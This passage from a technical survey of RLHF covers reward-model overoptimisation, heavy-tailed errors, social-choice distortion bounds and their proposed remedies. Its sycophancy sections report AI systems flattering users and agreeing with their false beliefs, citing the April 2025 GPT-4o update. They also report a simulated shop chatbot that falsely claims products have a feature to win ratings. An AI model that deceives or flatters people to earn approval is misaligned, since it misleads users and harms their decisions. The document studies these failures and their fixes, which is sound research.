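| Reward above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 4.6 |

If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.00015 could raise the average by at most 0.017. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy in the bottom row behaves like the reference policy in all but one answer in 100,000. If the extreme scores are errors, users get essentially no benefit from the training run, even though it looks very successful. "Catastrophic" here means no better than the starting model, though not necessarily worse.

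Kwa and colleagues also prove that true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true utility has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. The scores of two open reward models they examined, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best result in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimisation of ordinary reward models, although the independence assumption is also doubtful. Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward.

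Another option is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case. At order 2 it is

log Σ_y π(y)² / π_ref(y)

Because π(y) is squared, the divergence rises sharply when a response's probability increases by a large factor, even if the response is very rare, so both policies in the table have a divergence of 4.6. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far heavy-tailed rewards can inflate the average reward. In their experiments with artificial heavy-tailed rewards and with text built to attack the reward model, higher-order Rényi divergences kept the proxy reward closer to the gold reward than KL divergence did.

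### How much pessimism helps

All such remedies rely less on high scores, so they can miss responses that really are excellent. Two methods from 2026 aim to limit this caution to cases where it does more good than harm.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, work with sampling from a fixed model. A standard approach draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is its score between 0 and 1. A more pessimistic rule makes the probability proportional to r itself. At λ = 0.1, the exponential rule favours a response with a score of 1 over one with a score of 0.5 by 148 to 1, and the pessimistic rule by only 2 to 1. Best-of-Tails moves between these rules for each prompt, depending on how the top scores are spread. When many responses score close to the maximum, which Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail, it moves towards pessimism, because extreme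 scores are then a poor guide. When high scores are rare, it trusts them more. (This is a different use of "heavy tail" from that of Kwa and colleagues, since these scores have a ceiling.)

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on school and competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 samples per prompt. Under best-of-n, true quality typically rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. The pessimistic rule avoided the fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than the pessimistic rule and did not decline afterwards. It needs enough samples to estimate the spread, and they note that this estimate can be unreliable with fewer than 50.

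Standard robust optimisation considers every reward function within some distance δ of the fitted one and picks the policy whose worst-case reward is highest. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same reward function. This objective does not penalise a policy for earning low reward under a reward function if no other policy could earn more.

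Suppose three responses have fitted rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the errors in the three scores add up to at most δ = 2. Maximising the fitted reward always selects the first response. Maximising the worst-case reward selects each response a third of the time, because any response given more probability could be the one with the inflated score. Minimising worst-case regret selects them with probabilities of 53%, 43% and 3%. This hedges between the two high-scoring responses while still taking account of the third's much lower score.

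A language model has too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues approximate this by adding a bonus to the reward during training. They let δ grow as the policy moves away from the reference policy, and they use no explicit KL penalty. In their test, their method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms. Standard robust optimisation reached only 0.79, so in this test being pessimistic indiscriminately reduced performance more than the errors it was meant to guard against.

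### When the judgements are wrong

All these experiments take the gold model's labels, or the correct answer, as the truth. But human comparisons may be wrong about what is good for people. If they are, a reward model that fits them perfectly will reproduce the mistake, and more data or better robust methods won't remove it.

*Sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's view even when it is false, is the best-studied example. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases it. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and divide the possible responses into those that agree and those that don't. From the closed form for the trained policy, it follows that training multiplies the odds of agreement by

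(average of exp(r/λ) over agreeing responses) / (average of exp(r/λ) over the others)

where both averages use the reference policy's probabilities. Under weak optimisation, this ratio exceeds 1 when agreeing responses have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores dominate the averages, and the direction can change. Suppose that the reference policy agrees 20% of the time and that corrections all score 0.2. Agreeing responses score 0, except for one in a hundred that is charming enough to score 1. At λ = 1, training lowers agreement to 17%. At λ = 0.1, it raises agreement to 88%, nearly all of it charming. A developer who checked only a lightly trained model would draw the wrong conclusion.

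The reward gap comes from the annotators. If a Bradley–Terry model fits the population preferences exactly, agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones when the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response are positive on average across pairs containing one of each. Agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. If it wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins 54% overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative. Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that in the second case the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

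To measure how often reward models favour sycophancy, researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Optimising against these scores with best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts as n grew, and less sycophantic on the rest.

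Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims. When the ratio above exceeds 1, the correction subtracts λ times the logarithm of that ratio from the reward for agreeing responses. This brings agreement back to the reference policy's level but no lower. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, because optimising against a faulty one would cause the same problem. They did not test the correction, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

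### Ratings given too early

People may also judge a response before they can know whether it helped. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* using a simulated shop. A customer who wants a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, must ask a chatbot which of three products has it. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. If the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends, the chatbot can earn a good rating by falsely claiming that a product has the feature.

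Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) instead simulates the purchase and shows the result before asking for a rating. The simulated result does not depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so raising false hopes no longer improves the rating. A language model with 70 billion parameters played the customer and supplied the ratings for training. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Satisfaction and utility both rose during training with hindsight ratings, whereas with immediate ratings satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero.

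Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use two versions of the chatbot, one trained on each kind of rating:

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, so immediate ratings would not have shown which one was better. On average, the first chatbot's customers would have been better off buying nothing. The study supports the mechanism more strongly than the remedy. It is easy to simulate and check whether a television has 8K resolution, but the effects of medical or personal advice may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex situations will need other forms of simulation.

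### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar failure reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

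The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The checks before release, like the training signal, relied partly on user approval. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to trust the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add such a test and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect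 of the thumbs-up signal, so the episode is evidence that user approval can mislead both training and testing, but it does not show how much each change contributed.

### Nash learning inherits the problem

Nash learning replaces the scalar reward with a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Developers also fit this model to comparisons, and it can be wrong about rare responses just as a reward model can. If it wrongly predicts that a harmful answer in an odd style beats every other answer, then always giving that answer is the policy that no other policy beats under the model. Training cannot correct this error because it has no other source of information about what people want. Robust variants of Nash learning are designed to limit the damage.

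Predicted preferences, like the Borda scores in IPO, lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far an error can move the policy. With a KL penalty of weight λ, optimisation can raise the odds of one response relative to another by a factor of at most exp(1/λ), however wrong the preference model is. At λ = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so a faulty response that the reference policy gives once in a million answers stays rare. At λ = 0.05 it is about 485 million, which is too large to guarantee that the response stays rare.

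Neither the ceiling nor a more accurate preference model helps if people's judgements are mistaken. If most annotators prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, Nash learning will favour the flattering answer too.

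## The case that a scalar reward loses too much welfare

Even without the errors described in the previous section, when people judge responses correctly, the developer has unlimited comparisons, and every response can have its own score, no method can guarantee a distortion below T/C. Critics of the scalar reward argue that RLHF can lose far more welfare than this, and that the method causes the difference.

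Their main evidence is a set of lower bounds that Gölz and colleagues proved on the distortion of RLHF. Without a KL limit, the distortion is at least (1 − o(1)) · β, where o(1) shrinks to zero as β grows. For large β, this is twice T/C. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. If the developer does not draw the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large at any β. The same bounds apply to DPO, which has the same optimum as RLHF. The distortion of Nash learning, by contrast, does not exceed T/C in any of these settings.

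### Losing the same factor twice

A fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score, so the order of two responses can depend mostly on how each does against a third. Take β = 6, where T/C is 3.01, and this population:

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 0.62 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.4% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 94.7% | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Average welfare | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.011 |

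Suppose b makes up 90% of the comparison draws, and a and c make up 5% each. Then c wins 50.2% of its comparisons with b, while a ties with b. This gives c the highest Borda score, 50.09% against 50.06% for a. Without a KL limit, RLHF always returns c, which has a quarter of a's average welfare.

Strong preferences count for too little in two comparisons. Between b and c, the mild preferences of 97% of people outweigh the strong preference of the 2.9% who love b. Between a and b, the first group prefers b by 0.38 and picks it 91% of the time, while the second group prefers a by 1 and picks it 99.8% of the time, so the larger gap gets little extra weight. Comparing a and c directly would have helped, since a wins 51% of the time, but fewer than 3% of the comparisons between different responses involve that pair.

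The margins in this example are narrow, and the welfare at stake is only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the distortion of RLHF is at most (T/C)², which is 9.1 at β = 6, when draws are independent and there is no KL limit.

### When the favourite response is out of reach

A KL limit removes this ceiling. Suppose that a developer has comparisons of responses from several models. One strong model gives response c, which almost everyone loves. The developer is training a weaker model, which gives responses a and b half the time each and practically never c. Again β = 6, and the population is:

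| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Average welfare | 0.165 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The reference policy has an average welfare of about 0.088. Always giving a, or always giving b, has a KL divergence of log 2 from the reference policy, or about 0.69 nats. A limit of log 2 allows either, but it rules out always giving c if the reference policy's probability of c is small enough. The best available choice is clearly a, since nearly everyone prefers it to b and it wins 72% of direct comparisons.

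Now let c make up 99.8% of the comparison draws, and a and b 0.1% each. b wins 1.24% of its comparisons with c, while a wins only 1.16%.

The majority much prefer c to either alternative, so they pick a or b over c only by mistake, 0.67% of the time for a and 0.25% for b. When they choose between a and b directly, they pick a 73% of the time, 23 percentage points above an even split, but when each is compared with c, a's win rate among them is only 0.42 points higher than b's. The 1% who love b pick it over c almost every time and choose between a and c at random. This adds about half a point more to b's win rate against c than to a's, which is enough to put b ahead.

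To fit all three win rates, the scores would have to satisfy three conditions:

- r(b) is 4.38 below r(c), because b wins 1.24% of the time.
- r(a) is 4.44 below r(c), because a wins 1.16% of the time.
- r(a) is 0.96 above r(b), because a wins 72% of the time.

The first two conditions place b 0.07 above a, which contradicts the third. The three conditions would be consistent if everyone had the same utilities. They conflict here because the 1% largely determine how a's result against c differs from b's, while the 99% determine the result of comparing a with b directly.

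The fit has to misstate something, and the logistic loss weights each pair by how often it appears. Annotators see a against c about a thousand times as often as a against b, and the same goes for b against c. The best fit therefore sacrifices the rare pair:

| Comparison | True win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| b beats c | 1.24% | 1.22% |
| a beats c | 1.16% | 1.19% |
| a beats b | 72.4% | 49.3% |

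The fitted model is off by 0.02 points on the common pairs but by 23 points on a versus b, the only pair that matters for training this policy. Testing the model on new comparisons from the same source would do little to reveal this error, because only about one in 2,000 comparisons of different responses is between a and b.

The reward now ranks b above a, so RLHF moves the policy towards b. In the limit, average welfare falls from the untrained model's 0.088 to 0.01, even though the data contain the information needed to avoid this. Choosing a would have given 0.165, which is 16.5 times as much. That ratio is more than five times what the comparisons make unavoidable.

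When 1% of people are in the minority, the fitted gap between b and a is 0.028, and the penalty weight λ must fall to about 0.008 for b to make up 97% of answers. The example is less fragile with a slightly larger minority. Gölz and colleagues use a share of 10/(10 + e^β), which is 2.4% at β = 6. The fitted gap is then 0.33, and b reaches 97% of answers at λ = 0.1. Average welfare falls from 0.093 to 0.029, whereas always answering a would give 0.163.

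### Why the loss grows exponentially

As β rises, the majority make fewer mistakes, so their preference for a over b affects comparisons with c less and less. They pick b over c with probability about e^(−β), and a over c with probability about e^(1−β). A minority of roughly that size is enough to put b ahead. The average welfare of b equals the size of the minority, so it shrinks like e^(−β), far faster than the average welfare of a, which is close to 1/β. The ratio of a's welfare to b's therefore grows like e^β/β.

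The next table compares the three cases. Its last column uses the smallest minority that still puts b ahead when nearly all the comparison draws are c.

| β | Unavoidable for any method | Worst case for RLHF without a KL limit | Worst case for RLHF with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 to 5.50 | at least 6.4 |
| 6 | 3.01 | 4.34 to 9.09 | at least 20 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 6.15 to 16.0 | at least 108 |
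| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 | at least 640 |

At β = 4.6, the KL-limited case is bad but not astronomical. The exponential matters most if people's choices contain very little noise.

### When most comparisons are between neighbours

So far, the developer has drawn the two responses in each pair independently. In practice, the choice of one response may depend on the other, as when a developer mostly compares each new version of an answer with the one before it. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF can then lose almost all of the welfare.

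Their construction uses three equally large groups and a chain of responses. The first response is worth 1/3 to everyone. To make the next one, take the group that values the current response most and cut its utility to zero, then raise the utility of the other two groups by slightly less than half of what the first group lost. Total welfare falls. But the logistic curve flattens as gaps grow, so two moderate gains count for more than one large loss, and the new response beats the old one. At β = 6 the chain begins like this:

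| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average welfare | Wins against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | |
| Second | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.323 | 51.5% |
| Third | 0.21 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.299 | 53.4% |
| Fourth | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.256 | 56.8% |
| Fifth | 0 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.232 | 53.5% |

If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours, the fitted reward rises at every step, and the last response in the chain gets the highest score. The first response would beat the fifth 61% of the time, but hardly anyone is asked to compare them. Average welfare approaches zero as the chain gets longer, so the distortion has no upper bound. But the decline is slow. At β = 6, average welfare takes well over a hundred steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value.

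Gölz and colleagues see a similar risk in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models. Its users compare responses from two anonymous models, and the site fits one Bradley–Terry score per model. Even if models were drawn independently for comparison, the top-ranked model could be about β times less useful to the average user than another model on the list. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not independent. Gölz and colleagues show that the method permits such an error, but not that the leaderboard's actual ranking is wrong.

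### Overruling a unanimous preference

When each response can have its own score, a response that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher reward. This can fail when the scores depend on shared parameters, as Luise Ge and colleagues proved for linear rewards. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains Ge and colleagues' counterexample and extends the result.

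The counterexample needs only two features, which might be detail and politeness. Two thirds of annotators want more of both and weight them equally. The other third want less detail and do not care about politeness. Take three responses:

| Response | Detail | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

Annotators choose without noise, so two thirds prefer a to b and the same two thirds prefer b to c. Because the two splits are equal, the best-fitting reward has the same gap between the scores of a and b as between those of b and c. But a differs from b by only one unit of detail, while b differs from c by one unit of detail and one of politeness. The gaps can be equal only if the reward gives politeness no weight.

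We now add a near copy of each response. The copy of c is very slightly less detailed than c, and more polite by twice that amount. Both groups prefer the copy, the first because it gains more politeness than it loses detail, and the second because it is less detailed. The fitted reward still depends almost entirely on detail, so it ranks the copy below the original. The unanimous comparison has little influence on the fit because the two responses are so similar. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the model as having a limited budget, which is influenced most by common comparisons and by comparisons between very different responses.

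More flexible reward models do not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it persists for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, with suitable limits on their parameters. Each polynomial counterexample is built for a particular degree, and the number of responses it needs rises from 8 at degree 2 to 112 at degree 10. They also find that linear rewards can respect unanimity in an idealised setting where comparisons cover all directions of the feature space evenly and have equal lengths, so the choice of comparison data is a possible remedy.

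Complete agreement is rare among a large group of annotators, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a developer trains on a few written principles and treats each one as a voter. A reward model could then score one response above another that is both more helpful and less toxic. The proofs show that such mistakes are possible, but not how often large reward models make them. The mistakes come from a shortage of parameters, since a scalar reward that can score each response independently respects unanimity.

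### Counting paraphrases as evidence

Even free scores depend on how many versions of each answer are in the data. In the out-of-reach example, c made up 99.8% of the comparison draws. Such a share can arise without the developer choosing it, because language models tend to produce the same answer in many wordings. If the dataset contains 998 paraphrases of c, one a and one b, drawing responses uniformly gives the same result.

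With a single copy of c and the 1% minority, a would have a Borda score of 41% and b only 26%, so the reward would correctly rank a above b. Once there are 562 copies of c, b overtakes a. With the 2.4% minority, 54 copies are enough. Adding these paraphrases changes nobody's preferences and adds no information about a or b.

Halpern and colleagues describe Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang's (2025) formal treatment of this problem. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if, when a response very similar to an existing one is added, the two get nearly the same reward and the rewards of all the other responses barely change. Standard Bradley–Terry fitting does not have this property.

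Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang also propose a remedy that keeps the scalar reward. They represent responses as points in a space and weight each by the share of the space closer to it than to any other candidate, so paraphrases split one region's weight. If a, b and c each occupied a third of the space, a would rank above b no matter how many paraphrases of c the developer added. The method provably makes the reward robust when the population preference changes smoothly across the space, but someone has to decide which responses count as close. The problem also arises without a scalar reward. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can affect a maximal lottery, the probability distribution that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise votes, although exact duplicates do not.

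### How far the comparison data must differ from the model

The β = 6 example with a KL limit depends on a mismatch between the comparison distribution μ, in which c makes up 99.8% of draws, and the reference policy π_ref, which almost never produces c. In the version with a 2.4% minority and λ = 0.1, π_ref must give c a probability below about 10^(−18) for c to stay under 1% of the trained policy's answers. With a 1% minority, at the λ that brings b to 97%, that probability must be below about 10^(−237). If c were more likely than these limits allow, training would begin to favour it, and average welfare would rise towards 0.99.

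Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that their exponential bound relies on the difference between μ and π_ref. When the two are the same, their only lower bound for RLHF is the one that grows in proportion to β. Defenders of RLHF dispute that such a mismatch is a fair test. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch and not to RLHF itself.

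## The case for keeping the scalar reward

Defenders of RLHF accept that a scalar reward can go badly wrong when people compare responses that the model never gives. They see this as a fault in the data that a developer can avoid by having people compare the model's own responses. With such data, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee any method can offer. Changes to the labels or the loss may correct some of its other errors.

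### Asking about the model's own responses

In the β = 6 example with a KL limit, 99% of people love c, the model gives a and b half the time each, and RLHF moves it towards b, which only 1% of people like. Suppose the developer instead draws both responses in each pair from the reference policy, so that μ = π_ref. Nearly every comparison of two different responses is then between a and b. Because a wins 72% of those comparisons, the fitted reward is 0.96 higher for a than for b, and training moves the policy towards a. This raises average welfare from 0.088 to 0.122 at λ = 1, and to 0.165 at λ = 0.1, which is practically the best the KL limit allows.

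The match does not have to be close. For b to overtake a, c must make up more than 99.6% of the draws, or more than 96.4% in the version with a 2.4% minority.

### A lower ceiling without a KL limit

Matching the two distributions removes the exponential loss in this example, but RLHF still ranks responses by Borda score. Without a KL limit, the earlier ceiling on its distortion was (T/C)², where T is the steepest slope of the choice curve and C the slope of its chord. Alipour and Goyal lower the ceiling to

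2T/C = β · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

This is twice the loss that no method can avoid. At β = 4.6 it is 4.69, against an optimum of 2.34 and an earlier ceiling of 5.50. At β = 10 the ceiling drops from 25 to 10. (Below a β of about 3.8, the older bound is the tighter one.)

The argument is short. Let ŷ be the response with the highest Borda score, y* the one with the highest average welfare, and W(μ) the average welfare of a response drawn from μ. Imagine a response worth 0 to everyone, and let p₀ be its Borda score. Because the choice curve is never steeper than T, the utility of ŷ can lift its score above p₀ only so far:

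Borda(ŷ) ≤ p₀ + T · W(ŷ)

The chord gives a bound in the other direction for y*:

Borda(y*) ≥ p₀ + C · (W(y*) − W(μ))

To see why, consider a person who likes y* at least as much as some rival. The worthless response would beat that rival at most half the time, while y* beats the rival more than half the time, with a win rate that exceeds one half by at least C times the utility gap. For a person who prefers the rival, y* still does no worse against it than the worthless response would.

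Since ŷ has the higher Borda score, the two bounds combine into

T · W(ŷ) ≥ C · (W(y*) − W(μ))

The highest Borda score is also at least one half, because the average score under μ is exactly one half. The worthless response scores at most 1/2 − C · W(μ), so

T · W(ŷ) ≥ C · W(μ)

Adding the last two lines gives 2T · W(ŷ) ≥ C · W(y*), which is the new ceiling. This argument adds the two losses that Gölz and colleagues multiplied. It holds for any comparison distribution, provided the developer draws the two responses independently.

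Borda also compares well with some familiar alternatives. Alipour and Goyal study plurality, which counts only each person's favourite. Many good responses can split the vote and let a poor one win, so plurality's distortion can reach about 200 at β = 6 with several hundred candidates. Picking a random person and returning their favourite does even worse as the number of candidates grows.

### What a KL limit changes

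Alipour and Goyal leave policies under a KL limit as an open question, but their argument extends to one important case, because ŷ and y* can be policies rather than single responses. Suppose the developer uses the Borda score itself as the reward, as IPO does. The trained policy then has the highest average Borda score of all permitted policies, so the first inequality holds. The second can fail, because every permitted policy may score far below one half, as happened when nearly all comparisons were with c. But if μ = π_ref, the reference policy scores exactly one half against its own responses. The trained policy scores at least as much, so the ceiling of 2T/C holds under any KL limit.

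This does not settle the matter for RLHF and DPO, because their fitted reward ranks responses in the same order as the Borda score but with different gaps between them. On the logistic scale, going from a 50% win rate to 73% adds one unit of reward, and so does going from 99% to 99.6%. A policy that can move only a limited distance may therefore make small improvements near the top of the scale instead of larger ones in the middle. Gölz and colleagues identify this as the main technical obstacle, because a proof with a KL limit has to account for the size of the rewards as well as their order.

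Even so, RLHF cannot lower the average Borda score, because it multiplies each response's probability by a factor that rises with that score. With μ = π_ref, the trained policy therefore beats the reference policy at least half the time, whatever the value of λ. By the linearisation lemma, it keeps at least 43% of the starting welfare at β = 4.6. That bound is weak, and training can still reduce welfare. In the Pell Grant example, average welfare fell from 0.54 to 0.50 even though the distributions matched.

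Oko and colleagues prove a stronger result for RLHF with reward clipping, which replaces any score outside a fixed range with the nearest endpoint. If the range has width R, optimisation can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(R/λ), so an extreme score cannot dominate the policy. They derive matching upper and lower bounds on the distortion for several strengths of the KL penalty. In a representative regime, the distortion is of order β · B, up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the log density ratio between μ and π_ref. When the two distributions match, B can be a constant, and the distortion is of order β, the best possible rate.

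The closed form for the trained policy suggests why a logarithm should appear. Training multiplies the odds of c against b by a factor that is exponential in the reward gap, about 4 × 10^15 with a 2.4% minority and λ = 0.1. The mismatch must exceed this factor to keep c unlikely after training.

The bound is linear in B, so an exponential loss requires an enormous mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a distortion of 640 at β = 10 needs a B of about 64, which means some response must be roughly 10^28 times as common in the comparisons as in the reference policy. The KL-limited example at β = 6 had this kind of mismatch.

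In a lay summary, Oko and colleagues write that RLHF can be "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model" when the distributions match. Their bound is looser than this suggests, because a distortion of order β still allows substantial losses.

### Labelling by majority

A developer can also change the implicit voting rule without changing the reward model. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins seven of its ten individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so Borda and RLHF both rank red first even though most people like blue best.

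Suppose the developer asks all five people about each pair and records only the majority's answer. Blue now beats both other colours, red beats green, and the fitted reward ranks blue first. This method matches Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. If one response beats every other by majority, the rule always ranks it first, a property called *Condorcet consistency*. If the majority preferences form a single ranking, the rule reproduces it, a property called *pairwise majority consistency*. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Borda lacks pairwise majority consistency.

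According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that RLHF has both properties if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This may be because, with one label per pair, every observed win rate is 0 or 1. A response's average win rate is then the share of its comparisons that it won, so Borda and Copeland agree.

But a single label comes from one annotator, so if the population splits 60 to 40 on a pair, the label will reflect the minority's view 40% of the time. And when a reward model learns from many similar pairs, their labels average out into something like a population win rate, which again produces a Borda ranking. To follow the population's majorities, a developer needs several annotators per pair.

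Labelling each pair by the majority vote of several annotators would largely fix the β = 6 example with a KL limit. The majority prefers c to both a and b, and a to b, so once the labels follow the majority, comparisons with c no longer favour b. With one label per pair, b overtook a when c was 281 times as common in the draws as a and b combined. With the majority of three annotators, c would have to be about 5,500 times as common, and with the majority of five, more than 100,000 times.

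Majority labels discard the margins, which are the only sign of how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, omission wins 58.5% of individual comparisons but about 66% of majority votes among five annotators. The fitted reward gap therefore rises from 0.34 to 0.65, which has nearly the same effect on the policy as halving λ. Adding more annotators widens the gap further, so the poorer students hear about the grant even less often.

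Copeland does not have a better worst case either. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound of 2T/C on its distortion, and show that the distortion can come arbitrarily close to β when β is large. They also prove a lower bound of about 5β/8 for rules that always return a single response and use only rounded margins. The proof uses three responses in a Condorcet cycle, each beating the next by the same small margin. The rounded margins do not distinguish the three, so the rule's choice depends only on their labels, and under one of the three possible labellings it picks the response with very low welfare. A randomised rule can choose each response with probability one third, which secures at least a third of the best response's welfare.

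### Fitting the sign of a preference

Another repair keeps one label per comparison and changes the loss. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) first explain what the logistic loss does in a population with mixed preferences. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, with that person's own vector of weights. If the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution, RLHF recovers a weighted average of these vectors. Each person counts in proportion to how unpredictable their choices are, so people with strong preferences count for little because they choose very predictably.

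The sign estimator chooses the reward that agrees with as many individual choices as possible. It uses only which of two scores is higher, not how far apart they are. It recovers the order of average welfare if individual utilities are symmetric around the average, meaning that for every group some distance above the average, there is an equally large group the same distance below.

To prove this, let t be the difference in average welfare between y and y', and let e be the amount by which one person's own welfare difference departs from t. The population preference is the average of σ(β · (t + e)) over people. If t = 0, the effects of positive and negative e cancel by symmetry, and the win rate is exactly one half. Raising t raises everyone's chance of picking y, so y wins more than half the time exactly when its average welfare is higher. A reward that follows the majority in each pair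 therefore follows average welfare too.

Symmetry holds in a standard economic model of varied tastes, where people's weights follow a normal distribution. There, the estimator's error in the direction of the average weight vector shrinks like n^(−1/3) in the number of comparisons n, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons. General methods that try to learn the whole distribution of tastes converge more slowly as the number of features grows, and are useless with thousands of features.

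Counting agreements exactly is computationally hard and gives no gradient to train on, so Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth curve that they sharpen during training. They cannot use the usual convex approximations because those would bring back something close to the logistic loss.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 "digital twins", simulations of real people based on interviews of about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from a public dataset on helpfulness. The researchers fitted a utility function to each twin's estimated preferences and used these functions to simulate choices. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average weight vectors was 63° for RLHF and 41° for the sign estimator. The estimated reward disagreed with average welfare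 on about 13% of pairs under RLHF and just under 8% under the sign estimator. A method that sorts people into two groups and fits a reward to each did better than RLHF but worse than the sign estimator, even though it used data on who gave each answer.

The twins' tastes were not symmetric, so the result is some evidence that the method tolerates departures from its assumption of symmetry. But the people were simulated, and the utilities treated as true were fitted. The test also measured how the reward ordered pairs, not the welfare of a trained policy.

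The assumption also excludes the populations that cause the unavoidable loss, such as the one in the Pell Grant example, where preferences are far from symmetric. Omission wins most comparisons there, so the sign estimator would choose it, just as RLHF does. The method corrects the errors that come from combining many comparisons into one reward, but it does not account for a minority with much more at stake.

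### Changing the size of the reward

A reward can also rank responses correctly and still produce a disappointing policy. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any increasing transformation of a reward preserves the ranking, and ask whether some transformations are better for training than others.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom to counter the biases of the starting model. Suppose a model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values the first at 1 and the second at 2. At λ = 1, training on these values raises the neutral response's share only to 23%, and the user's expected utility is 1.23. Training with rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises the share to 69% and expected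 utility to 1.69.

They then derive the best reward when scores must lie between 0 and a maximum R. Raising the reward of a response changes the user's expected utility U by

π(y) · (u(y) − U)/λ

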